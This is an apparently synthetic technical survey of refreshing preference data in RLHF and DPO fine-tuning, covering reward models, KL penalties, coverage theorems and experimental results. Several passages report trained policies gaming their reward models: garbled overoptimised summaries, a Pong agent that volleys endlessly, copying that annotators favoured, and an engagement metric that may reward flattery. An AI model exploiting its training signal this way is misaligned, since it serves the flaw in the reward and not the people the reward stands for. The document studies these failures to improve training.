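# Refreshing preference data during language model fine-tuning: better coverage and the risk of distributional shift

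## The preference-training loop and what it means to refresh its data

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually comes after pre-training on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good examples. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want, such as tact or faithfulness in a summary, are hard to define with rules, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

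Each judgement is about responses from a particular version of the model. As training changes the model, its new responses drift away from the ones people judged. Many developers therefore refresh the preference data by pausing training at intervals, sampling responses from the updated model, and collecting new judgements on them before training again.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The *policy* is the language model under training. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or an *AI judge*, a language model that labels comparisons.

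Training begins with sampling. For each prompt the developer draws two responses and an annotator picks one. After some thousands of these choices, the developer fits a *reward model* (some papers call it a preference model), which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

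Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A gap in Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one chess player beats another. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual labels as probable as possible under this formula.

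The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning alone. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for responses similar to those that annotators compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate for any others.

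The developer then trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference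 policy. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones in small steps.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary at that strength. Because its strength varies so much, a KL penalty in a training recipe is weak evidence that the policy stayed where the reward model is reliable.

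Direct preference optimisation (*DPO*) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. What remains can serve as the policy's own implied score for a response, $s(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the developer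 fits it to the comparisons directly by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO averages its loss over stored comparisons. This is convenient, but it means that a plain DPO run, unlike PPO, never generates responses from the current policy during training. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy once, has people label them, and trains on that fixed set. In practice, many developers download a public dataset instead.

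### Why old comparisons go stale

Stiennon and colleagues printed summaries of one Reddit post from a 6.7-billion-parameter model at three stages of training. The post's writer has two jobs, forgot to tell one boss about the schedule at the other, got no shifts this week, and asks how to make amends. After pre-training alone, the summary was "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." After supervised fine-tuning, it mentioned the schedule but gave the wrong consequence, that the writer had been scheduled for the wrong week. After training on human comparisons, it included the forgotten schedule, the missing shifts and the question. The overall ratings were 2, 3 and 5 out of 7, respectively.

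Suppose that every comparison dates from the two earlier stages. Those pairs compare vague summaries with specific ones and wrong summaries with right ones, so they provide ample evidence that detail and accuracy matter. Once the policy gets the facts right nearly every time, its summaries differ mainly in emphasis, tone or padding, and the old comparisons contain few pairs that differ only in those ways. Training still pushes the policy toward whichever summaries the reward model happens to score higher, even though little data supports those scores.

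Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately trained a policy too hard against an early reward model, and its summaries became garbled and repetitive. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of quite different posts used almost the same phrases, and several ended with "pls halp".

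*Distributional shift* is the gap between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it now has to score. *Coverage* is how well the sampled responses represent those that the target policy, the one the developer is trying to reach, would give. *Overoptimisation* is the point past which true quality falls as the reward-model score rises. Because human judgement at every training step costs too much, researchers who study overoptimisation often use a large reward model, called a *gold reward model*, in place of human judges.

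The shift can be enormous when measured as a probability ratio. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Sampling from the starting model again would almost never produce the responses that the trained policy gives, so the old comparisons cover different texts. But the ratio concerns exact wordings, and a reward model may still accurately score a new wording of a familiar answer. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much less accurate the scores become.

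### How the practice began

Labelling throughout training is as old as the method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. The agent acted, people compared recent clips and the reward model was refitted, all at the same time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the scheme to language models and warned that a reward model fitted only to the starting model's samples would face a "large distributional shift". They also found continuous collection difficult, because a bug in any component broke the whole run and they often noticed lapses in labelling quality only after training had ended. They recommended working in batches, which Stiennon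 and colleagues did in 2020. Two years later Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week for about five weeks and proposed the name "iterated online RLHF". They wanted better calibration, so that a response with a predicted 73% chance of winning would win 73% of the time. Their reward models were badly calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there, and a policy trained to score highly was the obvious source of more.

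### One refresh round, step by step

A *refresh round* is one cycle of sampling from the updated policy, labelling the samples and retraining. The steps below combine the procedures used in these projects.

1. Freeze the current policy and choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt. Comparisons between responses from the current policy, or a very recent version of it, are *on-policy data*; comparisons between responses from older versions or other models are *off-policy data*. Many teams mix the two. Stiennon and colleagues also drew on the initial policy and on human-written summaries, and Bai and colleagues ran several snapshots at once, partly because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's answers.
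3. Show each pair to a person or an AI judge and record the preference.
4. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
5. Fit a reward model to the enlarged set. With DPO this step falls away.
6. Train the policy against the new reward model under the KL penalty, or train it on the comparisons with DPO.
7. Have annotators compare the new policy's responses with those of an earlier one, and decide whether another round is worth its cost. Ziegler and colleagues gathered such checks against the starting model throughout training and then reused them as training data.

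### What "online" does and does not tell the reader

Papers describe at least three practices as online, and only one of them refreshes anything.

"Refreshing" sometimes means sampling new responses from the current policy. Every PPO run does this, even one whose reward model was trained on comparisons several years old, but nobody has judged the new responses.

Refreshing the data sometimes means scoring fresh samples with a fixed reward model and turning the scores into labels. Dong and colleagues could not afford human annotators, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it to label new pairs from each updated policy. This can improve the policy; Dong and colleagues conjecture that a model that judges responses generalises better than one that has to write them. But the reward model itself does not improve, so if it misjudges some unfamiliar kind of response,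 it mislabels that kind of response again in the next cycle.

Refreshing preference data sometimes means collecting new labels on the new responses. Only this is truly a refresh, because only new labels add information about preferences that the reward model did not already contain. An AI judge is a borderline case because it is also a fixed model. Its labels count as new if it has something the reward model lacks, such as written criteria or better knowledge of the subject, but not if it is just a copy of the reward model.

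Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, so the terms are a poor guide to how a loop refreshed its data. Stiennon and colleagues called their method "offline", although they sent out repeated batches for labelling and retrained each time. Dong and colleagues call theirs "online", although it uses no new human labels. Bai and colleagues note that their use of "online" is unconventional, because they train a new model in each round instead of updating the same one. To judge whether a loop was run well, it helps to know where the labels in the latest round came from.

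### Two errors that new labels treat differently

When a policy starts producing unfamiliar responses, two different things can go wrong: the reward model extrapolates badly, or the annotator misjudges.

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training and none afterwards. For the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it volleyed the ball endlessly. The labels came automatically from the true game score, so the error lay in the reward model and not in annotators' judgements. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent reached situations where that part was not enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes such failures to very limited feedback combined with a reward model that must generalise from it to inputs absent from its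 training. New labels address this problem directly because they supply evidence about inputs where the reward model had been extrapolating.

In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, annotators labelled fresh outputs throughout training, some 60,000 labels in all, and the developers refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. The policy still ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators nonetheless preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of cases. The developers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied text is quick to verify. Fresh labels did not fix the problem because annotators favoured copying in every batch. Stiennon and colleagues responded by changing the labelling process, giving annotators detailed instructions and regular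 feedback and continually checking their agreement with the researchers.

Annotator errors that come from a shared habit differ from random noise because a majority vote doesn't remove them. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority view of three annotators instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, since random errors partly cancel out.

A single response can involve both errors. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, while the other was fluent but wrongly put the total number of electors at 270 rather than 538. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher, perhaps because people had written it and the training data contained only model-written text. Labelling more such pairs would help if the annotators noticed the false figure. But Bai and colleagues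 did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and report that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

A developer can tell the two errors apart by having trusted experts judge a small sample of the policy's current responses. If the annotators agree with the experts and the reward model does not, another refresh round should help. If the annotators agree with the reward model but not with the experts, more labels from the same people under the same instructions will reinforce the mistake.

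## How new comparisons widen coverage

How much a refresh round helps depends partly on how far it improves coverage. The simplest measure of coverage is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of interest and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ supplied the responses in the data. (If another model supplied them, its probabilities go in the denominator.) A ratio of 100 means that some response is 100 times as likely under $\pi$ as in the data. Confusingly, a large number means poor coverage. The best possible value is 1, when the two policies are identical.

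The largest ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. If the squared error averages 0.01 on the reference policy's responses and no response is more than 100 times as likely under the new policy, the squared error averages at most 1 on the new policy's responses. An error of 0.1 in the gap between two scores turns a predicted 50% preference into about 52%, and an error of 1 turns it into about 73%.

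### How much coverage DPO and reinforcement learning need

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy, as PPO does. It finds that the two methods need different kinds of coverage.

Under *global coverage*, the ratio must stay below some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. This condition is very strict, because one possible policy always gives the same response, however rare that response is in the data. If each token (a word or part of a word) in a 100-token response had a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{30}$. Under *local coverage*, the ratio only has to stay below a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ for policies within a given KL divergence of the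 reference policy.

Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the mean squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, or of the policy's implied score in the case of DPO. The shortfall is the amount by which the trained policy falls below the best achievable value of the penalised objective. Up to constant factors, Song and colleagues proved that

$$\text{shortfall of DPO} \lesssim C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_r}, \qquad \text{shortfall of reinforcement learning} \lesssim C_{\text{loc}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_r}.$$

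DPO provably has no guarantee when global coverage fails, because some policy will fit the data well and still do arbitrarily badly on the objective.

The local guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It covers policies up to a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the reward model's largest possible score. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is 40, which is loose. KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay low even when a policy makes one rare response vastly more likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and separately assume that the local ratio is reasonably small.

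### Why DPO can favour responses absent from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, so every stored comparison is between A and B. Annotators like the two equally. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implied scores of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 5% each and C the remaining 90%.

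Because a sensible training run might never lower A and B that far, Song and colleagues proved their result under a stricter condition, in which the implied scores of A and B must each be nearly right, not just right relative to each other. Even then, if both scores are too low by 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the probabilities of A and B shrink by about 10%, and the lost probability goes to C. The KL divergence is then infinite because the reference policy never gives C. Real language models give every response some tiny probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite.

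Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the current policy. Once C appears in the samples, the KL penalty applies to it and pushes its probability down. This works only if the reward model's score for C has an upper limit, since a high enough score would outweigh any penalty. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, which sets such a limit.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The KL divergence fell from about 69 with plain DPO to 49 with the penalty, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 44% to 50.5%. Since the method used no new labels, at least part of the benefit of online training comes from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own samples.

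Moving probability onto unseen responses sometimes helps. In a simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 artificial responses by 16 numerical features and generated comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more likely, while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, so comparing two of them gave no information about any other. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, good and bad alike. The unseen responses would count as uncovered in both simulations under the probability ratio. The results differed because the labelled responses shared features with the unseen ones only in the first simulation.

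### From fresh samples to fresh labels

The reinforcement learning that Song and colleagues analysed still uses a reward model trained once, on fixed labels. Their theorem therefore supports sampling from the current policy but does not show that new preference labels help. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) makes the same distinction for DPO. As a developer samples more pairs from the current policy, the objective of online DPO approaches that of reinforcement learning, but if a reward model supplies the labels, its extrapolation errors remain.

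Pessimistic training, which discounts the scores of responses that the data cover badly, can also lower the coverage requirement without any new data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a method that needs the data to cover only the target policy. But the number of comparisons in its guarantee grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

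In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave an early argument that new labels improve coverage. They use "online" only for training that collects new labels from annotators. Their procedure starts from stored comparisons. In each round it pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy and adds the labelled pairs to the data. Their bound on the shortfall contains a term that depends on how precisely the accumulated comparisons measure the difference between the target policy and the reference policy. As the current policy approaches the target, the new pairs sample that difference more directly, so the term should shrink faster than it would with more old data.

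Xiong and colleagues expected this last step to hold in typical cases. Their final bound does not account for any coverage the new data add. They also assumed that the stored comparisons already partly cover the target and are about as numerous as the new ones. They considered that realistic because the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

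### Counting the pairs that carry information

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) formalized and proved this expectation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They measure coverage by *feature covariance*, or how much the features of a policy's responses vary from one sample to the next. Comparing two responses with identical features cannot show which features annotators prefer. The average squared difference in a feature between two randomly sampled responses is twice that feature's variance, so a policy with more variance produces more informative pairs. The coverage ratio is the smallest number $C$ such that the target policy's variance is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's variance for every feature and every weighted combination of features. This ratio never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller.

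If a policy answers a prompt with a good answer with probability $p$ and an ordinary one otherwise, two independent samples are of different kinds with probability $2p(1-p)$, since either one can be the good answer. Only these mixed pairs provide evidence on whether annotators prefer good answers. The single feature is 1 for a good answer and 0 for an ordinary one, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. If the target policy gives good answers half the time, its variance is $0.25$ and the covariance ratio is $0.25/(p(1-p))$.

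| Probability of a good answer | Mixed pairs in 1,000 | Covariance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20 | about 25 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 420 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1 |

At the start, 98% of the labelling budget goes to pairs in which both answers are of the same kind. Those pairs may show which of two good answers is better, but they don't help decide whether to give good answers more often.

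Suppose that annotators prefer the good answer in 80% of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. With a $\beta$ of about 0.3, a policy that starts at 1% good answers has a target of 50%. An estimate of the gap from 20 mixed pairs has a standard error of about 0.56. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the updated policy gives good answers 14% of the time, and if it is one standard error too high, 86%. In either case, the next 1,000 pairs drawn from the updated policy contain about 234 mixed ones, which narrow the range to between 37% and 63%. A second batch from the starting policy would narrow it only to between 21% and 79%. Collecting 234 mixed pairs from the starting policy would take about 12 batches.

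### The theorem

Kim and colleagues study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x, y)}$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ is a list of $d$ features and $\theta$ a list of weights that training adjusts. The reference policy has all its weights at zero, and the target has weights $\theta^*$ at a distance of at most $R$ from zero. Let $C(r)$ be the worst covariance ratio among all policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. At the target itself it equals 1, and it can never exceed $e^{2r}$.

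The first result is about learners that have only pairs from the starting policy. With $n$ such pairs, no method of any kind can guarantee an error in the weights below the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \, C(R)}{n}}.$$

The developer needs four times as many pairs to halve the error, and the number of pairs needed for any given error is proportional to $C(R)$. Kim and colleagues obtain this worst-case result from a target that spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible responses and a starting policy that almost never gives some of them.

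The second result is about a single refresh round. If the current weights are within $r_k$ of the target's, and the developer labels $n$ fresh pairs from the current policy and trains on them with DPO, then with high probability the new distance satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \text{constant} \times \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

The coverage of the policy that produced a batch determines the error after the update. A smaller error gives the updated policy better coverage, so the next batch of the same size reduces the error further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The improvement doesn't require any special effort to produce diverse answers.

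In a numerical example of this recursion, the starting distance is 3 and the covariance ratio takes its worst-case value, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, so it starts at 403. The batch size is chosen to halve the distance in the first round. Over four rounds the distance falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.08, and the covariance ratio falls from 403 to 20, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.2. Progress then almost stops, because one batch of that size cannot give a more precise estimate of the weights. A developer who kept sampling from the starting policy would need over 300 batches to get as close.

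Reducing the error in the weights to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total with a fixed dataset, and on the order of $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with on-policy DPO. If $C = 1{,}000$ and we ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100,000 comparisons with a fixed dataset and about 2,300 with on-policy DPO. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10 million with a fixed dataset and about 4,600 with on-policy DPO.

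The last figure is too optimistic. The paper's introduction gives only the logarithmic term, but the full result is the larger of that term and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $R = 4$ and an error of 0.01, the second term is 160,000, so on-policy sampling is still better by a factor of about 60, rather than 2,000. Fresh sampling removes the penalty for a bad starting point, but greater precision still requires more data. The constants are also large, so these figures are useful for comparing rates of growth but not for deciding how many labels a real project should buy.

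The theorem has some bearing on how to spread labels over the rounds. Kim and colleagues show that, under a further condition on how quickly coverage improves, batches can shrink after the first, with a large final batch to supply the precision. They conclude that developers may gain from labelling more early on, when coverage is bad, and again at the end. However, their algorithm trains each round only on the newest batch, whereas most developers keep the old comparisons. On-policy DPO also outperformed off-policy DPO in their experiments.

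### Too few good answers, or too few bad ones

The theorem requires a first batch of at least the order of $C(R)$ pairs. If good answers have a probability of 0.0001, a batch of 1,000 pairs contains 0.2 mixed pairs on average, and about four batches in five contain none. Retraining on a batch with no mixed pairs provides no signal to move the policy towards the good answers, so the next batch is no more likely to contain a mixed pair.

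Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can go on for a very long time. They consider a prompt with only two possible responses and a version of online DPO that labels one new pair per round. For any small enough $\beta$ there is a starting policy with which, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for

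$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is only six, so the result matters only when the KL penalty is weak and the target can be far from the starting policy. Sampling from the current policy is no cure, because the current policy hardly ever gives the better response either. The same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for DPO in large batches.

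Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the labels that training needs separately from the responses the model must generate. Online DPO needs at least as many labels as the smaller of the target's largest probability ratio and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The probability ratio is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting policy before a good one turns up by chance. Deliberate exploration, in which the developer chooses responses for their novelty, can remove this requirement for labels. But Foster and colleagues proved that the same lower bound then applies to the number of responses the model must generate.

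A developer can check for this problem before paying for labels by sampling many responses to each of a set of prompts and looking for acceptable ones. If each response has a 1% chance of being acceptable, a sample of 300 will contain no acceptable responses about 5% of the time. If none turn up, another refresh round is unlikely to help until the developer improves the starting model or adds answers from another source.

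Coverage can also shrink when most answers are good, because the share of mixed pairs, $2p(1-p)$, peaks at $p = 0.5$. If the target gives 99% good answers, fresh batches become more informative until half the policy's answers are good, then less informative. A batch from the target has only 20 mixed pairs in 1,000. Kim and colleagues account for this by assuming that the target's responses keep some minimum variance in every direction, and the batch size they require grows as that minimum shrinks. In the example, the required batch is 25 times larger for a 99% target than for a 50% target.

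Coverage does not necessarily improve with every update, because training often narrows a policy's range of answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats coverage collapse as a danger in its own right and proves that one algorithm, KimiPO, preserves coverage. The number of samples required for this guarantee grows with the base model's coverage ratio.

### Labels that no single score explains

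Kim and colleagues assume exact labels, meaning that annotators choose between answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula for one fixed reward. Annotators can therefore sometimes choose the worse answer. If they consistently prefer something other than what the developer wants, the loop still converges, but to the annotators' preferences.

A different problem arises when no set of scores fits the choices. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, perhaps because they notice a different quality in each pair. The best-fitting scores rank A first and C last if the data are mostly A-B and B-C pairs, but B first and A last if the data are mostly B-C and C-A pairs. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the rankings differ only because the developer sampled different pairs.

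*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses DPO for arbitrary preferences. The DPO loss always has a single best policy, but that policy solves a problem that depends on the sampling distribution as well as the preferences and the reference policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming Bradley-Terry. Relative to the reference policy, DPO gives more probability to responses that are chosen more often than rejected, and the resulting policy can be very different from the one reinforcement learning produces.

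The theorem of Kim and colleagues depends on a fixed target that each round approaches. When preferences are cyclic, the new mix of pairs in a refresh round can change DPO's target policy. The trained policy may then keep shifting from round to round, no matter how many labels each batch contains.

### When the model cannot represent the target

The remaining assumption is that some setting of the weights reproduces the target policy exactly. Foster and colleagues point out that the theorem's policy class includes a language model in which training changes only the last layer, and they cite some evidence that fine-tuning whole networks behaves similarly. Nobody can check that some setting of such a model's weights matches the target for every prompt.

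If it does not, Kim and colleagues say that their results still hold with an extra error term, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the damage can be serious. In an example with three responses and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO produces a policy with a lower expected reward than the one it started from. The policy class is too restricted to match all three preferences at once, so DPO fits a compromise that gives the most weight to the most frequent pairs. When one particular pair is much more common than the other two, DPO improves the policy.

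The paper concludes that global coverage is not enough for DPO to reach the best policy. Song and colleagues proved that it is enough if DPO has already fitted the rewards accurately on the reference policy's responses, but a model that cannot represent the target may be unable to fit them that accurately.

A refresh round changes how often each pair appears in the data, so it can repair or cause such a failure. A separate reward model gives some protection. In the same example, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward even though the policy class was too small, because this method only has to find a better policy within the class, not fit every comparison with the policy's own probabilities.

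## How much fresh data helps, and when other data does as well

Experiments are a better guide than coverage theory to what a refresh round adds in practice, but their results disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the fresh data with. Fresh data usually works better than data from earlier versions of the same model, but it is often no better than responses from a different and often stronger model.

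### Later data against earlier data

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred their online models to models trained only on earlier data. However, the online models were trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. To remove both advantages, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial models. The other combined about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial models, policies already trained with reinforcement learning, and rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping those that an early reward model scored highest). Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

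With the same number of labels, replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with later ones produced a better model. The test doesn't separate the effect of rejection sampling from that of the newer policies. The prompts also differed, because each run took its training prompts largely from its own comparisons, and people may ask a better assistant different questions. The test covered only helpfulness, as crowdworkers judged it.

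The later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial models, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the online policies. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. Somewhat lower accuracy on a new batch is therefore normal and doesn't by itself mean the labels are bad.

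### Fresh prompts and fresh labels in a live product

The largest published example of repeated refreshing comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled conversations from its traffic, had annotators rank alternative replies, retrained the reward models and trained the next version. They ran week-long A/B tests, giving the new model to randomly chosen users while others kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

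Those gains also reflect other changes, such as adding image generation, but one A/B test isolated the age of the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning on two sets of prompts, one from the latest model's traffic and one from the traffic of earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth (the amount of engagement per user among those who engaged) and 1.6% more engagement breadth (how regularly the average user engaged during the week). Letting users request images raised breadth by a similar 1.7%, and replacing online DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the scores of several responses to each prompt, raised it by 1.5%.

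A prompt in this system is a partial conversation that includes the model's own earlier replies, so recent prompts reflect the kinds of conversation the policy now has. In both arms, though, the policy generated new final replies during training and a reward model scored them. The test is therefore evidence for fresh prompts, but it does not directly measure the effect of fresh labels.

Engagement is also a poor measure of benefit to users. People may chat for longer because a character is good company, or because it flatters them or is hard to stop talking to, and the metric counts all of these equally. It doesn't reward accuracy either. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68% for Meta's own Llama model of the same size.

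The evidence that fresh labels help comes from reward model accuracy. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on labels collected up to September 2024 and tested it on that month's batch and three later ones. In pre-recorded conversations, it predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the September batch but only 56% to 58% on the later ones. In live conversations between annotators and the model, accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, about the level of chance. Adding the December labels to the training data raised accuracy on the December batch from 62% to 74% for recorded conversations and from 55% to 67% for live ones, with little loss on earlier batches.

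These gains are large, but they may not all come from changes in the policy, because the product, its users and some of the questions annotators were asked also changed over those months. The figures are also for the reward model, and Nie and colleagues did not test how much worse the next policy would have been without the new labels.

### Several rounds against several passes

A developer with a fixed dataset can also train on it for longer. Kim and colleagues compared this with fresh sampling. They trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts using five rounds of on-policy DPO, sampling new pairs before each round. They trained another copy for five passes over the pairs from the first round. The copy trained on fixed data got worse after the first pass, while the on-policy model kept improving. These results are averages over five runs.

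In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported a similar early peak for DPO on fixed data. Their study used Google's PaLM 2 models and an AI judge that labelled new responses during training. Tang and colleagues also found that year that online training outperformed offline training, although the gap was smallest on general chat.

Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares the model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias toward long responses.

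| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| On-policy REBEL | 32.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with corrected rewards | 32.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3, which beat the first on-policy round and gave about 70% of the improvement from three on-policy rounds. The advantage of sampling new responses didn't appear until the second round. It also didn't extend to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the off-policy model scored slightly higher than the final on-policy one.

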